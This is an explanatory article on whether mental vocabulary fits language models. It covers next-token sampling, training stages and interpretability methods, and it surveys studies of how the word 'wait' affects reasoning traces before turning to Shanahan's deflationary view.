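# Whether language models consider, believe and decide: mental words and next-token prediction

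## How a language model produces text, and which words are in dispute

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the words it receives to compute a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Other software picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Companies build products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. People who use these products, and many of the researchers who study them, describe them in words normally used for people. They say that a model "considered" an objection, "believes" the shop is shut or "decided" to stop. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether those words are accurate, a handy shorthand or a mistake, and part of the disagreement depends on what exactly the program does.

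Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to travel by coach or train. The chatbot writes "Let me consider both options", compares price and journey time, and recommends the train. The person later tells a friend that the chatbot "decided" on the train.

The model produced the word "consider", while "decided" is a person's description of what the model did. That description is an ordinary one, which may be true, false or too vague to be either. The model's own word is harder to assess, because a program that has learned from human writing how replies tend to begin could print "let me consider" whether or not anything in it resembles considering. It is also possible to accept either word and reject the other. Perhaps the program did settle on the train, in some good sense of "settle", but the comparison it printed played no part in that.

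In a footnote to *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, separates words that models generate from words that humans generate about models. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) deals with the words models generate, and one of its headings covers output that suggests internal states, such as wording that implies understanding or self-assessment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "anthropomorphism" for people attributing human-like properties to something that is not human, and uses "anthropomorphic design" for human-like cues that designers include deliberately, such as first-person self-reference. "Let me consider" fits "anthropomorphic design" only loosely, because a designer may have wanted it there, or the model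 may produce it only because many human answers start that way.

### Aboutness, purpose and consciousness

Philosophers say that a state has intentionality when it is about something or represents something. A belief, for example, is always a belief that something is so. The idea has medieval roots, and Franz Brentano revived it in 1874 as the feature that distinguishes mental phenomena from physical ones. Intentional vocabulary means words for states or acts that are about something, such as "believe", "want", "consider" and "decide".

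In everyday English "intentional" means "on purpose", which causes much confusion about the term "intentionality". Someone's belief that the shop closes at five has intentionality because it is about the shop, though she never set out to believe it. Acting on purpose also involves intentionality, since an intention is about what one means to do, but most states that are about something involve no purpose.

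Consciousness is also a separate matter. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that the shop closes at five, without experiencing that belief at the time. Some philosophers hold that intentionality ultimately depends on consciousness, but that is a theory about intentionality, not part of its definition. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that calling a system competent, or an agent, does not show that it experiences anything or has a welfare of its own.

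A printed timetable is about trains, though nobody supposes that the paper believes anything. A reader can likewise take "the train is faster" on the screen to be about a train and leave open whether any state of the program is about one. Even the claim that the words on the screen are about a train is disputed. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the position in its title, while Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several philosophers who think that a model's words inherit their reference from the human writing in its training data.

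### One step of generation

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model scores the candidates for one position only. It does not score whole sentences, and could not, because there are too many possibilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of twenty tokens.

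Each token in the text then becomes a list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a long series of computations called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example text "New Orleans is in". At every layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector for "in" takes up information from "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The numbers that the network computes along the way are called activations. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. The prediction depends only on the vector that the last layer computes at the last position, so everything relevant to the next token has to reach that vector. If it does, the model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and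 "banana" a low one.

Attention is a weighted average. The network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value, from the vector at each position. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query by the key of every position up to and including that one, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of the three-word text "refund order please". At the position of "please", the products are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. After scaling, the weights are about 31 per cent for "refund", 44 per cent for "order" and 25 per cent for "please". A real model repeats this with many sets of queries and keys at every layer.

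The final vector then has to become a choice among tokens. For each token in the vocabulary the model holds another learned vector, and multiplying the two (plus a constant for that token) gives the token's score, or logit. Logits can be any size, including negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the model's operator can change. The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

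If the vocabulary had only three tokens, their scores after "I would go with the" in the travel reply might be 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the third column below. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps between the scores.

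| Candidate token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| first | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| cheaper | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.665 selects "second", a draw from 0.665 up to 0.910 selects "first", and the rest select "cheaper". A draw of 0.70 therefore selects "first". With the same scores at temperature 0.5, the same draw selects "second", because any draw below 0.867 now selects that token. A setting and a random number can therefore change what the person in the example tells the friend, which is one reason "decided" needs care.

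Operators can also exclude the least likely tokens before the draw, or skip the random draw and always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. (A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding.) The software then appends the selected token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive sampling, and it continues until the software selects a token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit.

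### What passes from one step to the next

Some results of earlier computation pass from step to step along with the words. When the model computes the distribution for the hundredth token, attention reads keys and values from the ninety-nine earlier positions, and those contain results that appear nowhere in the text. For instance, the activations at the position just before "second" were enough to fix a probability of 0.245 for "first". The text doesn't show that probability, but later positions can draw on those activations.

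Information never passes from later positions to earlier ones, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the activations at earlier positions. The software therefore stores the keys and values in what engineers call a key-value cache instead of recomputing them each time. The cache saves a great deal of computation but adds no information, because the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the tokens so far determine everything in it. If the software deleted the cache and ran the same tokens through the model again, it would get the same activations and the same next-token distribution. The random draw affects later text only through the token it selects. If a person had typed "second" at that point, the model would have continued from the same distribution as if the software had drawn that token.

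This equivalence holds in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three small open models on school mathematics problems with and without the cache, using the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in practice. The outputs diverged somewhere in every case, even under greedy decoding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the chosen tokens were identical. The title overstates the result, since the cached numbers differ from the recomputed ones by rounding error, which changes a token only where two candidates are almost tied.

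A near-tie between two tokens can change the text that follows, even at temperature 0. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reported 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because the server processes requests from many users in groups. The size of a group varies with how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which numbers are added, which affects rounding. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. Different answers to one question at temperature 0 are therefore an effect of rounding, and are not evidence that the model kept some hidden state between runs. As Herrmann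 and Levinstein note, each new conversation starts the model from the same point, with no memory of earlier prompts. Products that seem to remember a user put saved text back into the context. An "instance" here means a model's weights together with one particular text in its context.

### What training changes

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. The training program gives the model the beginning of a passage, the model computes its next-token distribution, and the program adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that came next in the passage would get a higher probability next time. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the passage continued with "second" in the example above, the error at temperature 1 is 0.41; if it continued with "first",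 the error is 1.41 and the adjustment is larger. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing any kind of text but poor at following instructions. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

Instruction tuning continues the training on a much smaller, curated set of prompts paired with good responses. The calculation can stay the same, with the tokens of the sample responses as the targets. After this stage, the model is likely to follow a question with an answer in the tone of the samples. If many sample responses begin by weighing up the options, the model's responses will too.

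Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores for its answers instead of on a text to match. In the version that uses human feedback, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, the model generates several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training gradually makes highly rated answers more probable; usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and does some of the rating. Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. (The name is standard and does not settle whether the text records any reasoning.) For these models, the score can come from an automatic check of the final answer, for example in mathematics. In both cases, training adjusts the model's probabilities to raise the scores, so they are no longer estimates of how some existing document would continue.

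Almost every argument about mental words includes the claim that a language model only predicts the next token. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* makes a strong version of this claim, that models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish", even when they are trained to answer questions. This is correct for pretraining and a fair description of instruction tuning. For reinforcement learning, it fits only the form of the model's output, which is a distribution over next tokens at every stage of training.

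Even where it is true that a model was trained only to predict tokens, that doesn't settle how it gets its predictions right. Consider a training text that contains "37 × 24 = 888". A model could achieve a low error by storing that line or by having some procedure for multiplying, and the training objective is the same in both cases. Millière and Buckner call the step from "trained to predict tokens" to "does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot reason" the redescription fallacy. Herrmann and Levinstein make the point with an analogy to evolution, in which a process that maximises reproductive fitness partly shaped human beings, who still track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Shanahan draws a sceptical conclusion about belief from the mechanism, but he bases it on more than the training objective. If the step is a fallacy, that counts only against arguments that rely on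 it, and gives no reason to think that a given model has beliefs or weighs anything. Finding out what happens between the input and the distribution requires examining the model itself.

### Looking inside: probes and steering

Researchers can inspect every activation in a model, which is far more access than any brain scan gives. But there are a great many activations, and none is labelled. Researchers mostly use two methods to interpret them, and subject-verb agreement illustrates both. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

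A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For example, the researcher can run many sentences through the model, save the activation vector $h$ at one layer for each, and record whether the subject is singular or plural. The probe then learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If it also sorts new sentences correctly, the information is present in the activations at that layer. The model may not use that information, though, because a probe can find a pattern that has no effect on the model's later computation.

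Steering tests for that effect. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model is running, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and checks whether the output changes. The vector $v$ might be the average activation for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after a singular subject, and its output is otherwise unaffected, then something in that direction helps to produce the verb. The second condition is needed because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow. Millière and Buckner cite another intervention based on the same principle, in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations made its verbs agree with their subjects less well.

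The best-known case that combines reading and intervening is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. Researchers found that probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they altered the activations as if the piece on one square belonged to the other player, the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Training only on next-token prediction had therefore produced intermediate states that track something the tokens do not spell out. Later analysis found that the model computes the board state using many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb rather than a single consistent procedure. Millière and Buckner say it is more controversial whether ordinary language models exploit a comparable correspondence to the real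 world.

### The model and the chat system

So far "the model" has meant the network that computes the distribution, but most people who say that "it decided" are talking about a larger system. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explains that a large language model, in the strict sense, is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over next tokens. It does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. A simple chatbot adds two loops. An inner loop samples tokens repeatedly until there is a reply, and an outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies, so that the model always receives the conversation so far.

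A chat system must also get the function to continue the text as a conversation. In his 2022 paper, Shanahan describes a system that does this with an untuned model by placing a hidden preface before the user's question. The preface introduces a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI agent and gives a few sample questions with answers, so a fitting reply is the likely continuation. Instruction tuning has since replaced much of what the preface did, though chat products still commonly put hidden instructions before the user's words.

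Many current systems also let the text trigger actions. Software around the model reads the output, detects a request to search a database or run code, carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next call. Hydari and Iqbal's running example is a customer-support agent that handles refunds. Given the same message from the same customer, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. A difference of one sampled token can be enough to make the runs diverge.

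So the "it" in "it decided on the second" could refer to the function, an instance of it, the chat system with its loops and hidden instructions, or, on some views, the character that the text presents as its speaker. These do not all have the same properties. Given the words "I would go with the", the function returns a probability of 0.665 for "second" and 0.245 for "first" every time, apart from rounding differences, but it never selects either word. The sampling loop, which is part of the chat system, does the selecting.

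## How "wait", "but" and "therefore" change what comes next

Suppose the chatbot comparing coach and train has just written "The train takes two hours and the coach takes four." If the next word is "Therefore", the text will probably recommend the train, whereas if it is "But", the rest of the sentence will probably favour the coach, perhaps because the fare is lower. Neither word adds a fact about trains or coaches, yet each makes some continuations much more likely than others.

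Linguists call such words discourse markers. Deborah Schiffrin's *Discourse Markers* (1987), which draws on recorded conversations, describes "oh", "well", "but", "so" and several others as bracketing units of talk so that listeners can tell how the units fit together. Bruce Fraser's *What are discourse markers?* (1999) has a narrower definition, under which a marker relates the segment it introduces to the one before it. "But" marks a contrast and "therefore" a conclusion. "Wait" fits less neatly because it is a request to stop. People also say it to themselves when they notice that what they have just said may be wrong.

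A person who says "wait" has normally just noticed a mistake. A language model might write the word because something in its activations tracks an error, or only because the word is common at that point in similar texts. In both cases the word may change what the model writes next, and researchers can measure that effect without knowing why the model wrote it.

### Where models get the words

Ordinary documents are full of "but" and "therefore", so a base model learns in pretraining what tends to follow them. "Wait" at the start of a line of mathematics is much rarer. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for its origin by counting the word in the output of open models at different stages of training, mostly on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, wrote "wait" 0.04 times per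 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. Among models whose base lacked the word, 13 of the 14 fine-tuned on reasoning traces began to use it.

Reinforcement learning alone almost never led models to use "wait", even when they became much better at mathematics. In 18 runs, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent (the starting score is low partly because of the prompt format) and wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens.

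If a model already uses "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on the word depends on the training recipe. OLMo-3's own recipe raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 traces whose sentences open with "Wait", which brought its rate to 7.52, and then applied a different recipe. The word disappeared from a sample of three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the training used English mathematics, so larger systems may behave differently. Still, a high count of "wait" mainly reflects what a model was trained on, which matters for the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gave models an "aha" moment. Newer base models may already use the word, as all four Qwen3.5 base models in the study do.

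### Testing a word by substitution

A model computes its next distribution from the tokens so far, whatever put them there. Let $x$ be the text up to some point and $w$ the next word. Then, for the same tokens and settings,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x,\ \text{the software drew } w) = P(\text{correct} \mid x,\ \text{a person typed } w)$$

The left side describes ordinary runs and the right side describes an experiment. In medicine the two usually differ, because patients who choose a drug differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their recovery. Here the only thing that separates a run with "Wait" from a run without it, given the same $x$, is the random draw. The effect of "Wait" at that point is therefore

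$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{correct} \mid x + \text{"Wait"}) - P(\text{correct} \mid x + \text{an alternative})$$

A researcher can estimate how "Wait" changes the chance of a correct answer by letting the model continue many times from the text with "Wait" and from the same text with a replacement, then counting the correct answers for each. The replacement could be drawn from the model's own distribution with "Wait" excluded, or it could be a fixed neutral word such as "Next".

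Comparing different texts does not estimate this quantity, because the earlier text affects both the probability of "Wait" and the chance of a correct answer. In an invented example of 2,000 runs, half have just reached a flawed step and half a sound one. After a flawed step, "Wait" has probability 0.4, and the run ends correctly 30 per cent of the time with it and 10 per cent without it. After a sound step, "Wait" has probability 0.1, and the run ends correctly 95 per cent of the time either way. Across all the runs, those with "Wait" end correctly 43 per cent of the time and those without it 61 per cent, even though "Wait" does not lower the chance of a correct answer after either kind of step.

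| Step just written | Next word | Runs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | "Wait" | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| Flawed | something else | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Sound | "Wait" | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Sound | something else | 900 | 855 | 45 |

"Wait" appears in 285 of the 870 wrong runs (33 per cent) and 215 of the 1,130 right runs (19 per cent). Runs with the word succeed 43 per cent of the time, and runs without it 61 per cent. "Wait" triples the chance of success after a flawed step and makes no difference after a sound one. It looks harmful in the totals because it is more common after flawed steps, and runs with flawed steps fail more often.

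The same table implies that if the software never allowed "Wait", overall accuracy would fall from 56.5 to 52.5 per cent. The drop is small, even though "Wait" triples the success rate after a flawed step, because the ban changes only the 400 runs in which the model would have written "Wait" after such a step, and most of those fail anyway. Typing "Wait" after every step would raise accuracy to 62.5 per cent.

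One weakness of substitution is that it can produce text the model would hardly ever write. The equation holds for any word, however improbable, but if "Wait" has a probability of one in a million at some point, the effect of typing it there may have little to do with its effect in ordinary runs. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) found that hand-made edits to reasoning traces had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks, compared with resampling the model's own continuations and selecting those with the desired property. Testing "Wait" is most informative at points where the model might well have written it, but might also have written something else.

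### "Wait" in right and wrong answers

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) report real figures of this misleading kind in *Oops, Wait*, and acknowledge that they are correlations. They gave reasoning models 230 questions from two mathematics benchmarks and one graduate-level science benchmark. At each blank line in a trace, they recorded the probability of each candidate for the first word of the next paragraph. They averaged these probabilities within each trace, then across traces, separately for those that ended in right answers and those that ended in wrong ones. The figures below are for R1-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model.

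| First word of a paragraph | Mean probability, right answers | Mean probability, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| But | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Wait | 15.4% | 25.8% |

The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models in the same series gave similar lists of words. The figure for "Wait" drops from 15.4 per cent to 0.03 per cent when averaged over every position in the text, because most positions are in the middle of a word, a formula or a phrase.

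The gap for "Wait" is in the same direction as in the invented case, and it would look the same whether the word helped, did nothing or did harm. Hard questions alone could produce it by causing both more flawed steps and more wrong answers. "Therefore" could likewise accompany right answers without contributing to them, because a run that is going well reaches conclusions. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, found that wrong responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model contained twice as many words like "wait" and "however" as right ones. They took this as a reason to doubt that the words help, but the count can't support that doubt without an experiment.

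There is better evidence that an error makes a model more likely to write "wait". Kou and colleagues took correct partial solutions, copied each with one arithmetic error added, and had the model continue both versions. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1 per cent of the flawed cases and 19.9 per cent of the sound ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent. The two versions differ only by the error, so the error must raise the probability of "wait". At the later rates, if half the partial solutions contain an error, seeing "wait" raises the odds that a given one does from even to nearly three to one. The test covers only simple arithmetic errors and doesn't show whether the model then recovers, which is the other half of the invented case.

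To see what happens to the answer around each "wait", Hwang and colleagues cut reasoning traces off at successive points, made the model answer from the incomplete reasoning, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In traces that end correctly, this probability tends to leap at one point instead of rising gradually. They call a "wait" before the leap a "rethink", as in "Wait, but actually", and a "wait" after it a "recall", as in "Wait, but let me double-check". s1.1-32B, which was trained on about 1,000 examples, wrote roughly 1.5 times as many "wait"s before the leap as R1-32B, which was trained on about 800,000. But each of those "wait"s was about a quarter as likely as R1-32B's to precede a large rise in the probability of the correct answer.

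So s1.1-32B seems to have learned the word from its small training set better than it learned when to use it. The labels need some care, however, because Hwang and colleagues assign them by position alone. Every "rethink" therefore comes before the leap by definition, whether or not the two are related.

A "wait" can also lead the model astray after it has reached the right answer, a possibility the invented case ruled out. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model solves a geometry problem correctly, makes a small calculation error while checking the result, and then gets stuck writing "Wait" repeatedly as it tries to resolve the contradiction.

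### How predictable the words are

Some researchers look for turning points in a trace by measuring how spread out the next-token distribution is. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The travel example had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for "second", "first" and "cheaper", which gives an entropy of 0.83. At half the temperature, more of the probability goes to "second" and the entropy falls to 0.44.

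*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the entropy of the next-token predictions for over a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At about half the positions the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only a fifth of positions exceeded 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since", "suppose" and "assume", while word endings and fragments of code or formulas had the lowest. Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three other models, where the most predictable 60 per cent of tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

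In their entropy study, Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forks" and support this with a temperature experiment. Lowering the temperature only at high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others. This is partly arithmetic, since a lower temperature hardly changes a distribution in which one token already has 99 per cent of the probability. The experiment shows that variety at the uncertain positions is useful, but not that those positions are choices between plans. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they are, because although most words that set out a plan have high entropy, fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens have a planning role. Many of the rest occur where several phrasings would work equally well.

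Ding and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter model gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88, which they call over-confidence. This seems to conflict with the studies above, which found "wait" among the least certain words.

Much of the answer lies in which positions they averaged over. Ding and colleagues looked only at places where the model had actually written "wait", and a model writes a word most often where its probability is high. Suppose "wait" has probability 0.9 at ten positions and 0.05 at ninety others. The average over all hundred positions is 0.135. The model will write the word about nine times at the ten positions and four or five times at the ninety, so the average over the places where it appears is about 0.62. They then used the 100 responses with the most "wait"s, which favours runs stuck in a loop, where the next "wait" is easy to predict. (The sample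 is also hard to square with their other figures, which imply nearly 40 "wait"s in an average response. The 100 responses with the most contain 492 in total, or about five each.)

Entropy is also a property of the whole distribution at a position, not of the token drawn there. If "wait" has probability 0.88 and a single other token has the remaining 0.12, the entropy is 0.37. If a hundred tokens share the 0.12 equally, the entropy is 0.92, which is well within the top fifth in the Qwen3-8B data. So a position where one token is much more likely than any other can still count as uncertain compared with the rest of the text, where most tokens are nearly certain. The two results also involve different models and different questions, so both can be right.

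High entropy also marks places where a trace can often stop. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, located the most uncertain stretches in traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, where "maybe", "wait" and "check" were among the most common words. Cutting each trace at the last such point and making the model answer removed 26.8 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 only from 92.8 to 92.6 per cent. Cutting at the fourth such point from the end removed 67.4 per cent of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The final stretch is mostly checking that changes nothing, much like the "recall" uses of "wait", but some of the earlier stretches are needed.

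### Banning the word and forcing it in

The software bans a word by setting its score to a large negative number before the softmax. The word's probability drops to practically zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion so that the total stays at 1. If "Wait" had probability 0.4, banning it makes each alternative about 1.67 times as likely.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned models from using "wait", "but", "however", "alternatively", "check", "maybe" and about ten other words. Under the ban, the reasoning model QwQ-32B's score rose from 91.25 to 95.5 per cent on one mathematics competition, fell from 73.3 to 71.3 on AIME 2024, and rose from 66.7 to 68.0 on AIME 2025. Its outputs were 16 to 31 per cent shorter. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so a difference of two points is less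 than one problem. Models that reason about images did worse under the ban. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, for example, fell from 34.75 to 27.5 per cent on one visual benchmark.

The results on mathematics are good evidence that these models don't need the word "wait" to solve such problems. They are weaker evidence about reconsidering a step, because a model that can't write "wait" can write something else that does the same job. In one trace from Wang and colleagues' suppression study, Qwen3-32B still identifies and discards a false root of an equation under the ban. Ding and colleagues got a similar result with a similar list of words on MATH-500, where accuracy stayed about the same and responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter.

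A later test by Hwang and colleagues had a different outcome. For each model, they banned either the five words most strongly linked with right answers or the five most strongly linked with wrong ones, and averaged accuracy over their three benchmarks.

| Model | No ban | Ban on words linked with right answers | Ban on words linked with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% |
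| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% |

In R1-32B and QwQ-32B, suppressing the words linked with wrong answers lowers scores more than suppressing those linked with right answers, as the invented case would predict. But the word lists undermine much of this comparison. For QwQ-32B, the words linked with wrong answers are "This", "If", "In", "The" and "Alternatively", so its loss of 4.6 points has nothing to do with "Wait". Banning words as common as "If" and "The" causes other problems. The list for R1-32B includes "Wait", but also "In" and "If". The two suppression studies do not contradict each other about "wait", since they banned different words and neither banned it alone.

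Forced insertion became well known through *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), in which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 reasoning traces. When the model was about to finish its trace, the software could append "Wait" to make it continue. This technique, which they called budget forcing, improved results. It is a real intervention, but it gives the model both a particular word and more text to work with. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the probability of the answer leaps once the number of "wait"s passes some internal threshold. That is a conjecture, and extra length would explain the gains just as well.

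Ding and colleagues ran a cleaner insertion experiment, though they measured its effect on later words, not on accuracy. They inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that had contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold, though it must have been very low to begin with. This is substitution as described above, and it shows that the word changes the distribution of later words. It also makes counts of "wait" harder to interpret, because thirty occurrences in one trace may reflect a single hesitation followed by repetitions that the first "wait" made more likely.

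Inserting either "Wait" or a neutral word at the same point, and comparing how often the model ends up right, would settle whether "wait" improves accuracy. Hwang and colleagues likewise say that establishing what the word does would take targeted interventions on individual "wait"s. Budget forcing and bans on whole lists of words are less targeted, so it is plausible but unproven that "wait" itself helps a model recover from a mistake.

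### What precedes "wait"

In the substitution test, the activations at earlier positions are the same with or without "Wait", and they affect the later text in both cases. So some of what follows a "wait" in an ordinary run may come from the earlier activations that made the word probable.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined that state in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning traces. They trained a crosscoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many separate directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. It does this jointly for two models, here the reasoning model and its base, so that researchers can see which features they share. There were 32,768 features, taken from a layer about halfway through the model. For each one, they estimated how much the probability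 of "wait" would change if that feature were zero at the position just before the word:

$$m_j = P(\text{wait} \mid x) - P(\text{wait} \mid x,\ f_j = 0)$$

Here $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. The feature promotes "wait" if $m_j$ is positive and suppresses it if $m_j$ is negative. Computing $m_j$ exactly would take a separate model run for each feature on each text, so they used a linear approximation and averaged it over 620 traces. They kept the 50 features that promoted the word most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

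They then steered the model with each feature while it looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. At high strength, many of the promoting features made the model produce only "WaitWait" and so on, which suggests that they contribute to little besides the word. The suppressing features had more varied effects. One made the model return to its initial approach, another made it repeat that it didn't know, and a third made it bring up unrelated facts about the news. Unexpectedly, steering positively with one of the promoting features made the model finish and give its answer, while steering negatively made it try again.

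The state just before "wait" therefore includes features that can send the text in different directions, and some of them make "wait" less likely. However, the steering examples all come from a single prompt, and some of the outputs are barely coherent. When Troitskii and colleagues steered with four of the features on 100 mathematics problems, three left accuracy within three percentage points of the original 81 per cent, and the fourth reduced it to 61 per cent. All four made the traces longer, and none clearly made the model better at finding its mistakes.

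## The view that the mechanism makes mental words misleading

A researcher can describe the experiments on "wait" using only tokens, probabilities and activations, without claiming that a model hesitated or noticed a mistake. Deflationists, who hold that ascribing mental states to language models is mistaken or unjustified, would like people to talk about the models that way in general. Their view still has active defenders. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that a chatbot answers questions or makes mistakes, because such wording can hide the limits of what they call "probabilistic automation systems". Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, say it is technically inaccurate to describe these systems as learning, thinking and deciding. Shanahan's 2022 paper has the most careful argument from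 the mechanism to the choice of words.

### What the model is being asked

Suppose someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, this person has, in an important sense, asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a huge body of human writing, and not who first walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is a good continuation of "Twinkle twinkle" and "the Shire" is a good continuation of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to".

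Readers treat these three continuations differently. The one about Armstrong is true because of what happened on the Moon, the one about Frodo is true only within Tolkien's story, and the line from the nursery rhyme hardly makes a claim. The model performs the same operation each time, and nothing in that operation marks the first continuation as one that should match the world.

Shanahan extends this to models trained on human ratings. He invents a politician, Boris Frump, whom some people love and others hate. An untuned model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or a crude insult. If the raters favour neutral answers, the tuned model will write something like "a well-known politician". Shanahan thinks tuning changes the question put to the model only slightly, from which words are likely to come next to which likely words the raters would approve of.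 He adds that one can think of the tuned model as an untuned one trained on a lot of extra text that the raters liked.

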